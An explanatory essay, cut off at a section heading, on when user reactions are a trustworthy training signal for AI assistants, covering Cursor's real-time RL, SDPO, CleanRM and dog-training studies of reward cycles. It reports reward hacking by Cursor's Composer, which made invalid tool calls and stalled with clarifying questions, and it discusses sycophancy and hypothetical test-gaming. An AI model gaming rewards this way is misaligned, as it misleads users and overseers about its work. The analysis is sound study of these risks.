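# User feedback as a training signal for AI assistants: when it can be trusted

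## What user feedback is, and when it counts as unbiased

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions, writes text or code, and carries out tasks for its user. User feedback is any reaction the user has to something the assistant did, if developers then use that reaction to train or adapt the assistant. Examples include giving an answer a thumbs-up, typing a complaint into the chat, and accepting a suggested line of code but deleting it ten minutes later.

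Companies want such reactions partly because of a known weakness in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, paid annotators compare or score answers under written guidelines, and training then favours the kind of answer they rated highly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators' preferences often differ from those of real users, who bring their own goals and contexts. But users' reactions may not measure the quality of the assistant's work, because people react not only to an answer but also to what they think the assistant is trying to do, what they expect it to learn from them, and what they believe it did.

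### The feedback loop

The assistant acts, the user reacts, the developers turn the reaction into a reward or a training example, and the changed assistant interacts with the same user again. A reward is a number that training is designed to maximize. The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. This rule is usually probabilistic, so the same request can get different answers.

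Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, is a simple case. It predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. A policy that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and shows nothing otherwise. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

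A reaction in words can carry more than a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) works through a chat in which a user wants a YES or NO to the question whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects: "I said YES or NO only". The method runs the same model over its own answer twice, once with the objection in view and once without. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it then computes

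log π(token | request, objection, earlier tokens) − log π(token | request, earlier tokens),

where π is the policy. If the objection makes a token more likely, training reinforces that token. If the objection makes it less likely, as one would expect for the superfluous "water is wet", training pushes it down.

A person or program still has to decide what a user's reaction is evidence of. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the task, the logged response and the user's next turn, and points out that one such turn may imply several changes, each suited to different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted corrections, complaints and repeated requests from real conversations and had a language model judge whether each one held a lesson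 that applied to every user with the same question. The model judged that 47.9% did, and a human checker marked 86.1% of a sample of 165 verdicts as correct. Their example of feedback without such a lesson is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The addition helps an assistant serve this user but would mislead it if treated as a lesson about pasta recipes in general.

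The developer then releases the new version, sometimes within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding model. The team collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), tests for regressions and releases the result, all in about five hours. Speed matters because the algorithm works best on reactions to the current version. With releases this frequent, a programmer can use two versions in one working day and start using the second with expectations formed by the first.

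### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an evaluation that the user gives, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a heart. Implicit feedback is a reaction that developers infer from the user's behaviour. In chat, a user might rephrase the request, correct an error or ask for something the answer left out. In coding, a programmer might keep an edit or revert it. Jackson and colleagues track how often Composer's edits persist in the codebase and how often users send dissatisfied follow-ups.

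Researchers disagree about which feedback is explicit and which is implicit. Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit, though a heart is clearly an evaluation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count a typed "Great job!" as implicit, presumably because nobody asked for a rating. Feedback in users' messages is much more common than heart reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, whereas Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations turn by turn and found feedback in more than half of the user turns late in a conversation. Most of that feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

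Reactions also differ in how much information they give the learner. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) distinguish evaluative feedback, which grades an action, from corrective feedback, which also gives the correct action. If an answer contains a wrong date, the reply "It was 1848" identifies the error and corrects it, whereas a thumbs-down only shows that the user disliked the answer.

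Most users give no feedback most of the time. To train a model that predicts hearts, Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a satisfied user who did not press the button counts the same as an annoyed one.

### Value plus noise

Much training on user feedback rests, usually without a word about it, on a simple equation:

feedback = value of the action + noise

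The value of an action *a*, written *V*(*a*), is how well it serves the user. Feedback can differ from this value because of noise, which averages out over many reactions (a slip of the thumb, a bad mood, a misread sentence), or bias, which remains however many reactions the developers collect. Feedback *F* is unbiased if *F* = *V*(*a*) + ε, where the error ε has an average of zero. With enough ratings, the average of unbiased feedback gets arbitrarily close to *V*(*a*).

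The equation also assumes that feedback is exogenous, meaning that it depends only on the action judged, not on the system that produced the action or on what that system will do with the reaction. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the usual assumption of recommendation algorithms: a user "likes" a given video with the same probability whichever algorithm picked it. The assumption lets developers reuse data, because a rating of an answer from last year's system would still hold for the same answer from this year's.

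Exogenous feedback can still be biased. If every user gives extra credit to any answer that opens with a compliment, the rating depends only on the answer but overstates its quality.

Tab's data allow an unbiased estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, as Jain says. But the estimate is unbiased with respect to the reward, which counts acceptances and doesn't measure how valuable a suggestion is. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the two differed in a rival product, Copilot. GitHub had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Its engineers then added a measure of how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

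### Why volume does not cure bias

In a hypothetical example, answer A truly pleases 60% of users, and answer B to the same question truly pleases 55%. B also flatters the user, which adds 10 percentage points to its ratings, so 65% of users give it a thumbs-up.

With 100 ratings for each answer, the expected gap is 5 points in B's favour, and the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 13 points. B comes out ahead roughly three times in four, A about one time in five, and they occasionally tie. A sensible analyst would call the result unclear. With 10,000 ratings each, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points and the chance that A comes out ahead falls below one in a trillion, so the larger sample will almost certainly lead the analyst to the wrong conclusion.

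In general, the expected squared error of an average rating equals bias² + variance/*n*, where *n* is the number of ratings, so collecting more ratings reduces only the second term. Bias is harmful when it favours one kind of answer, because training then produces more of that kind. If the bias were the same size for every answer, it would not change their ranking.

Flattery is a realistic example, since OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Han and colleagues found a different bias. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even when refusing was right, and the model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores.

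### Three beliefs behind a reaction

Flattery and refusals distort ratings through the content of the answer. A user's beliefs about the assistant can distort them too, even when the content stays exactly the same. The equation then needs another term:

feedback = value of the action + effect of the user's beliefs + noise

Three beliefs matter: what the assistant is after, what it will learn from the reaction, and what it actually did.

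Users who believe a system learns from their reactions have a reason to react in ways that steer it. Cen and colleagues contrast a naive user, who chooses whatever is most satisfying now, with a strategic user, who chooses what they expect to work out best over all future interactions. The two behave alike when only one interaction is left. When many are left, a strategic listener may skip a song they enjoy to avoid getting fifty more like it. In a music-player experiment by the same researchers, listeners used the like button differently depending on what they had heard about the algorithm. In chat, Liu and colleagues found users praising a model to coax it into harmful tasks. Such praise is meant to influence the model, so recording it as a rating misreads it.

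Even the meaning of a trainer's silence depends on this belief. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers told some trainers that the learner would take their silence as approval, and others that it would take it as disapproval. The meaning of the trainers' silence changed with the instruction. The survey also describes policy-dependent feedback, which is feedback on an action that changes with how the learner has been behaving. For example, a trainer may reward a slightly better action lavishly the first time and stop rewarding it once it has become routine, even though the action is as valuable as before.

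Users can only judge the action they think took place. A user who reads "all tests pass" and thanks the assistant is rating a program that passes its tests, whether or not the assistant has written one. Lang and Forré (2025) formalize this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In their model, a person scores an action by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they like it. These beliefs can be wrong because the person saw only part of what the system did, or saw everything but could not judge it, as with a long mathematical proof.

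### Goal attribution

Goal attribution is inferring from an agent's actions what it is trying to achieve. Bayes' rule gives the standard way to write such an inference:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is how probable a goal looks to the user after seeing the action. The right side multiplies the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way by the probability the user gave the goal beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we scale the products for all candidate goals to add up to 1. The formula is useful because it separates the two things that users' reading of an action depends on, though it doesn't assume that users do this arithmetic in their heads. Engineers make a related inference about people in inverse reinforcement learning, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, estimates the reward function that someone's demonstrations maximise.

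Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to tidy up a file, and the assistant asks which of two naming conventions to follow. It may be asking out of care, since a wrong guess would waste the programmer's time, or it may be stalling to put off work that could go badly. Suppose also that a careful assistant asks such a question 30% of the time and a stalling one 60% of the time (these numbers are invented too). For a user who starts out 90% confident that the assistant is careful, the weights are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for care and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for stalling, so the user ends up about 82% confident in care. For a user who starts at 40%, the weights are 0.12 and 0.36, and confidence falls to 25%. The first user answers the question and says thanks, while the second types "just do it" and presses thumbs-down.

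The log now holds a positive and a negative reaction to the same question in the same situation. Treating the difference as noise and averaging over it gives a result that depends on how many users distrust the assistant, which in turn depends on how the assistant has been behaving. If nine in ten users see the question as a sign of care, it gets 90% approval. After a month of evasive behaviour by the assistant, only half may see it that way, and the identical question gets 50%. Collecting more ratings would measure the approval rate more precisely, but the rate would still depend on users' trust.

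The user's suspicion is reasonable. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. To a user, one of those questions could look exactly like one asked out of care. The team noticed the behavior through monitoring and changed the reward. They write that the rate of editing would otherwise have dropped sharply.

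Researchers have interpreted user feedback in broadly three ways. The first is that feedback is a noisy label on an action, and developers can clean, average and train on these labels. The second is that feedback is a message to a learner, so its meaning depends on what the user is trying to teach and what the user thinks the learner already does. The third is that feedback is something the assistant learns to influence, so approval can rise because users' beliefs have changed, even though the assistant's work has not improved.

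## First view: feedback is a noisy label that can be cleaned and used

The idea that developers can clean, average and train on users' reactions is older than language models. TAMER, an early method for training agents, fitted a model to a human trainer's rewards. Today the makers of coding assistants apply this idea most openly. Cursor is one example, and another is Cognition, which writes that feedback from production directly drives its training runs.

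### Why train on real users

Companies mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and the argument for using real users starts with the flaws in those simulations. Jackson and colleagues note that Cursor can imitate the computer that runs Composer's commands much more easily than it can imitate the person giving the instructions. A second model can play that person, but its mistakes then enter the training. If the simulated user never objects to long explanations, the assistant learns that they are fine. Using real users removes this source of error. A model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

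Real reactions are also plentiful. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain, and users accept or reject every suggestion it displays without stopping to rate it. In chat, where ratings are rare, developers can use behaviour instead. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid crowd workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. A reward model (a model that predicts how much people will like an answer) was 55% accurate using the text alone and 64% accurate using these signals as well. That is a real gain from a low base, though few users would let a deployed assistant track their gaze.

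Nobody who holds this view needs every reaction to be right. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a method for adapting a model to individual users, writes the premise as an average:

E[*R*(next answer) − *R*(previous answer) | the user's message contains feedback] > 0

*R* is the user's satisfaction with an answer. The model may misunderstand a particular message, or the user may change their mind halfway through. The premise only requires that users who intervene get a better next answer on average. If that holds, a developer with enough conversations can learn from the average, even though many individual cases are misleading.

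### Cursor's real-time training

Composer's five-hour cycle follows from the mathematics of the method, which Jain explains for Tab. By the policy gradient theorem, the direction in which to adjust the weights is

∇*J* = E[∇ log π(action | situation) × reward],

where *J* is the average reward. The model acts with some randomness. For each action that reached a user, the team computes which change in the weights would make that action more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages over all the actions. Accepted suggestions thus become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

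The average has to cover actions from the policy that the team is currently training. Once the weights change, the reactions already collected are to a different policy, so Cursor needs fresh ones. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues add that even fresh data is noisy, so training needs large batches before it shows any progress. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

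The company reports an A/B test, which gives users one of two versions and compares the outcomes. With the retrained Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error.

Only a company with many users can detect effects this small. If one interaction in ten used to end in a dissatisfied follow-up (an invented figure) and the 3.13% is a relative change, distinguishing the drop from chance would take about 70,000 interactions with each version. Cursor presumably has far more than that, so random error is probably not the main worry.

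A more serious problem is that the figures, persisting edits and missing complaints, are similar to the signal Cursor trains on, so the test mostly confirms that training changed what it was meant to change. Some users may also have complained less just because the replies came sooner. Cursor does check each version for regressions before release using its own benchmark, CursorBench, which doesn't depend on users' reactions.

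### Learning from the follow-up message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses no reward. Its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), scores each token of the answer by the log-ratio given earlier. It divides the token's probability with the user's follow-up in context by its probability without the follow-up, then takes the logarithm.

A user might object to the answer "YES, water is wet" by saying "I said YES or NO only". In this example, with invented probabilities, the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.60 without the objection and 0.66 with it, so the score is log 1.1 ≈ 0.1. The comma after "YES" falls from 0.70 to 0.07, because a model given the objection would probably stop there, and its score is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. The next word, "water", falls only from 0.80 to 0.60 and scores about −0.3, since the sentence will probably continue once the comma is there.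 Most of the negative score therefore goes to the comma, where the answer went wrong. A thumbs-down would also have counted against the correct "YES".

On average, this training pulls the model's predictions without the follow-up towards its predictions with it, which is why it is called "self-distillation". It needs no annotators and no program to sort praise from complaint. If the user asks for an email and then types "What is 27\*4?", the second message barely changes the probabilities the model assigns to the email, so the weights barely change.

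The researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which users complained or asked for changes. WildChat is a public log of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers repeated the training for one model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random.

| Qwen3-8B on | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
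|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Training it to imitate the logged answers instead lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement came from what users wrote about those answers. But language models judged both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so nobody has shown that users preferred the new answers.

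SDPO also adapted quickly to individual tastes in a test where another language model played the user and judged the results. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. However, Cursor distrusts this kind of simulation.

The paper offers a theoretical reason to expect SDPO to serve users. It assumes that the model treats the follow-up as Bayesian evidence, and that users choose their next message roughly by how much it will benefit them. The average score of a whole answer *y* then equals

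*r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *r* is the user's hidden reward and *Z* is a normalising term. It is tempting to conclude that SDPO maximises *r*, but *Z* depends on the answer too. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user types next, *r* and log *Z* rise together and the score stays the same. Even in this idealised model, satisfaction counts only when it changes what users type. A happy user who closes the chat leaves nothing to learn from. About 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations consisted of one request and one answer, and SDPO could not use them.

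### When complaints make poor lessons

Liu and colleagues got much weaker results from similar data. They first tried the simplest version of this view, training models to favor answers that users praised and avoid answers that users complained about. Vicuna-7b's score on WildBench, a benchmark of long and complex requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to either 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which conversations they used. A second model, Mistral-7B, improved on some tests.

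Next, the researchers used the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each criticised answer twice, once given the complaint and once from scratch, and trained the small models on one set of rewrites or the other. On MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, the rewrites that used complaints led to higher scores than the others in three of four comparisons. For Vicuna trained on WildChat, they raised the score from 6.09 to 6.86, while the rewrites from scratch raised it to 6.38. On WildBench, the rewrites that used complaints led to lower scores in all four comparisons. The same Vicuna model scored 28.0 with the rewrites from scratch and 23.4 with those that used complaints, which was below its score before training.

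One of their explanations is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained on answers that take later complaints into account may learn to add things nobody asked for, as in the vegan pasta recipe example. SDPO has the same risk because it also moves the first answer towards what the user said only afterwards. SDPO's better results may be partly due to newer models or its token-by-token scores, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

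Feedback is also hard to find. With Liu and colleagues' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that human annotators had marked in full conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. A worse problem is that users sometimes praise models for going along with improper requests. The researchers found such cases when they inspected the requests that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than average. Training on larger batches would only reinforce that behavior. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that SDPO, too, cannot by itself tell benign from adversarial feedback.

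### The feedback users don't give

Averaging also requires that the people who react resemble those who don't. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, a study presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants about what stops them from giving good feedback. They identified four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the assistant drifts away from the goal, and the user restarts the chat or gives up.
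- **Verifiability:** checking the answer takes so much effort that the user skips it.
- **Communication:** the user knows something is wrong but cannot put it into words.
- **Informativeness:** the user types "try again" without adding what the assistant would need to know.

These barriers make the record understate failures. Someone who abandons a hopeless conversation leaves fewer complaints than someone who keeps trying, so the worst failures can look milder than the moderate ones. Several participants said they would accept a poor answer and fix it by hand, which a log of acceptances would count as a success. Cursor's measure of persisting edits is better here because it can detect the repair.

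Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Sharma and colleagues cite the WildFeedback figure that 3.89% of about a million conversations contain any. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and marked the user's second message as feedback in 30 of them. Their sample was small and its conversations were long, but the gap probably also reflects what each team counted as feedback and how much an automatic search misses.

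Better tools can help users supply better labels. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface in which users can highlight a passage and comment on it, compare versions side by side, or have the model ask what they meant. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of their feedback referred to the goal, up from 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% specified what to change, up from 66%. The feedback was not significantly clearer, and participants rated neither their productivity nor the final text significantly higher. Some found FeedbackGPT more tiring. Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on these labels.

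### Cleaning labels with a few trusted ones

If users' errors are systematic, developers can try to estimate them and subtract them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this with two error rates for every answer. The rate μ is the chance that a user who likes the answer reacts negatively, and ν is the chance that a user who dislikes it reacts positively. Then

P(positive reaction) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(user likes the answer) + ν.

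Pan and colleagues call these errors noise, even when they favour one kind of answer and so are bias in the sense used earlier. Their method is meant to remove both.

The flattering answer B pleased 55% of users but got a thumbs-up from 65%. If μ is zero, then ν, the share of displeased users who approved anyway, must be 0.10/0.45, or about 22%. To undo the error, CleanRM replaces each label *r* (1 for approval, 0 for disapproval) with (*r* − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). A thumbs-up still counts as 1, but a thumbs-down now counts as −0.29. The average over 65 thumbs-ups and 35 thumbs-downs is then 0.55, the true share of pleased users. CleanRM trains the reward model on the noisy labels by making a matching correction to the training loss (the measure of error that training minimises).

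The reactions alone can't reveal the 22%, because an accurate 65% would look the same. CleanRM therefore needs some labels that developers trust, from expert audits or repeated annotation. These labels made up 5% of the training data in the experiments. A small network estimates μ and ν for every answer, and the method uses these estimates to correct the noisy labels. It then uses a technique called optimal transport to find the pairing of corrected and trusted examples with the least total difference in meaning and label, and adjusts the estimates to shrink that difference. If experts disliked several flattering answers that users approved of, similar answers end up with a higher ν.

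In tests on three datasets, CleanRM predicted the true labels better than 20 other methods on the main measure, *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On the HelpSteer dataset, CleanRM scored 0.34, the best of the other methods scored 0.29, and a reward model trained directly on the noisy labels scored −0.19. CleanRM scored 0.10 with a single error rate for all answers, so letting the rate vary accounted for a little under half of its gain over the uncorrected model.

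Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if μ + ν is below 1, meaning that approval is still evidence of a good answer, and if the estimated error rates are correct. They tested the method on simulated errors, flipping labels at rates derived from another model's predictions, and real users may make errors that this simulation doesn't include. Repeated annotation removes careless mistakes from the trusted labels, but if annotators enjoy flattery as much as users do, those labels will still favor flattering answers.

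CleanRM also makes the exogeneity assumption, since it lets the error rates depend only on the request and the answer. When users lost trust in the assistant, approval of its clarifying question fell from 90% to 50%, even though the request and the question had not changed. With a correction calibrated in the first month, the fall would look like a drop in quality. Developers could keep buying new trusted labels, but they would need to know when the old ones were out of date.

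### Two reward hacks and the "bug report" reply

A model can also learn to exploit the way developers turn reactions into reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer, which calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. In one case, Cursor at first cleaned the training data by discarding every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because that way it never received a negative reward. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not penalize invalid calls, so invalid calls presumably became more likely on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

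The second hack was asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking another question never became worse than making the edit.

Jackson and colleagues reply that real users make hacks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They have a point, since Cursor did find and fix both problems. But a hack only becomes a bug report if somebody notices it. The team caught the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't credit users with finding either hack. Both hacks also left traces that are easy to count, invalid calls in one case and a falling rate of edits in the other.

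If Composer learned to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and users kept that code without complaining, both figures in Cursor's A/B test would improve. Cursor argues that increasing the reward leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but this hack would make that condition false.

Users will miss some of these hacks. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants described reviewing an answer's overall structure as "more of a gut check", and another admitted pasting in output without thinking when short of time. A hack can still be rewarded even if a few users notice it. Suppose Tab shows a flawed suggestion that people accept unless they spot the flaw, and a share *d* of them spot it. Under Jain's simplified reward, the suggestion earns 0.75(1 − *d*) − 0.25*d* = 0.75 − *d* on average, so showing it earns more than showing nothing as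 long as fewer than three quarters of users spot the flaw.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, partly because people who give up may do so politely. It also recommends adding verified outcomes where they exist. These will probably matter more for Cursor as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours and judge a complete outcome, which they think will make feedback rarer but clearer. That feedback may also be harder to use. Cursor notes in its post on Composer 2.5 that a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it difficult to tell which of the model's steps contributed to the result, and the user, who mainly sees the result, may not know either.

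## Second view: feedback is a message to a learner

On the view that feedback is a message, people praise and scold to tell a learner how to behave. A parent who gives a two-year-old candy for using the toilet is telling him that this was the right thing to do, not grading how well he did it, and expects him to understand. This view implies that developers have to interpret each reaction using a model of the teacher.

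Most of the evidence comes from people training virtual dogs, which is very different from chatting with an assistant. But when the training takes place on a small grid, researchers can set exactly what the learner does and what the teacher wants, then work out which reactions would make sense.

### Two ways to learn from praise

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of learner. Each is in a situation *s*, takes an action *a* and receives feedback *f*, a number from −1 (the worst punishment) to +1 (the best reward).

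A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action by the feedback that comes at once plus the most it can expect to collect afterwards:

*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *f*ₜ + max E[γ*f*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*f*ₜ₊₂ + … | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ]

The maximum is over all the ways the learner could behave later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later feedback. In each situation the learner takes the action with the highest *Q*, as in standard reinforcement learning.

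An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy π*, the rule that the teacher wants it to follow. It applies Bayes' rule to *h*, the history of everything that has happened so far:

P(π* | *h*) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(*f*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, π*)

It then takes the action that is most likely to be the correct one:

π(*s*) = argmaxₐ Σ 1[π*(*s*) = *a*] × P(π* | *h*)

The sum runs over all candidate target policies, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here the learner infers the person's goal, as the machine must also do in an assistance game. This reverses the roles in goal attribution, where the user infers the assistant's goal.

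The learner needs some idea of how teachers react. For their live experiments, Ho and colleagues assumed that the likelihood of feedback *f* is 1/(1 + e^(−2*f*)) after a correct action and 1/(1 + e^(2*f*)) after an incorrect one. Praise of 0.5 is 2.7 times as likely after a correct action, so a learner that started with even odds becomes 73% confident that it acted correctly. Feedback of zero is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the learner's confidence.

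The two learners therefore respond differently when praise stops. A reward-maximiser has no reason to repeat an action that no longer earns praise. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives this as one reason why machines trained with human rewards often unlearn what they knew, since people tend to stop rewarding a learner once it has succeeded. The paper also argues that a message can teach a learner about more than the action it follows. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair may work out that she also doesn't want him on the kitchen counter he was heading for, or near the shiny knife on it.

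If the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, both learners end up doing the same thing. Tab's separate suggestions are close to this case. The learners can end up behaving differently when a task takes several steps, as most work by coding agents does.

### Positive reward cycles

Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a garden path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she praises each step towards the house (+0.5), ignores steps back along the path (0) and gives him a biscuit when he goes in (+1), which ends the lesson.

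If Fido reads the praise as a sign that he is going the right way, he goes in. If he wants to collect as much reward as possible, then at the door he compares two plans. Going in earns 1. Stepping back and then forward again earns 0 and then 0.5, and he can repeat this forever, which is worth

0.5γ/(1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9 that comes to about 2.4, so he never enters the house. He stays outside whenever γ is above 0.78. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. They prove that if a fixed reward scheme contains a cycle worth more than the target behaviour, no reward-maximising learner will learn that behaviour, whichever algorithm it uses.

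The owner could break the cycle by rewarding Fido only when he enters the house, or by punishing each step back enough to cancel the praise for the next step forward. *Social is special* points out that the second remedy takes more work in longer tasks, because the teacher has to watch for every detour and set a punishment for it.

We can test how people use praise by watching whether they avoid such cycles, or remove them once the learner exploits them. Teachers should do this if they think of praise as a reward, but have no reason to if they think of it as a message.

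### How people taught the dogs

The experiments used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to reach the house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice. The other four tiles, at the bottom right, were garden. Online workers watched each step and chose a reaction on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

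In the first set of experiments, each of 39 participants reacted to 24 different dogs that took one step each, so no dog had a history. The researchers then checked whether a dog could earn a net positive reward by walking in a circle, which is called a positive reward cycle. For circles that crossed the garden, they used the participant's own answers about how much praise would make up for a scolding. Thirty-six of the 39 participants had created at least one positive reward cycle. The largest circle, up the path, across, and back down through the garden, earned a dog +1.20 on average.

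About as many participants rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, as rewarded only correct steps. Neither model predicted this. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the experiment, found just one participant whose reactions would have suited a reward-maximising dog. The results didn't depend on whether the scale offered physical rewards or words. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created cycles with shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of 40 with scolding and praise alone.

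In the second set, each participant taught one dog that seemed to learn, though the researchers had scripted its progress. On the last day, the dog walked the large circle. After two days of perfect behaviour, the circle still earned +0.67. In a longer version with 41 new participants, it earned +0.19 after seven perfect days, which could be due to chance. That result is less favourable to the message view, because people were tapering their rewards, as someone trying to remove a cycle might. Ho and colleagues reply that rewards for the steps along the circle were still well above zero, and that a teacher who wanted to break the cycle could easily have made its total reward negative.

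In the third set, 540 participants taught dogs that actually learned from their reactions. One version replaced the dogs with a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who learned in the same way. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and two inferred the target policy. All six could learn the task from a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished steps into the garden or back along the path.

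Human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably completed the task. The reward-maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise instead of finishing. Among them, those that planned ahead using a map of the grid did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding cycles that earned repeated praise.

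The participants' rewards shrank somewhat over the ten days of training, but no faster for learners that were exploiting them. In two of the three versions, some of the reward-maximisers received slightly more for steps along the way. This happened even though participants expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner later performed on its own.

There is strong evidence that people don't design their praise for a reward-maximiser, but weaker evidence about why they failed to adapt. Some participants may have noticed a problem without being able to identify it, and ten days of at most ten steps each left them little time to work it out. Ho and colleagues also note that they didn't test how people teach a learner presented as a robot or an AI. For a developer, the reason matters less than the result that users may keep rewarding a system that exploits their praise.

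Some of this could happen with an assistant that works in steps. A user who says thanks after each progress report presumably wants the job finished, but an assistant that maximises total thanks would do better by splitting the job into more reports.

### The same step after bad and good behaviour

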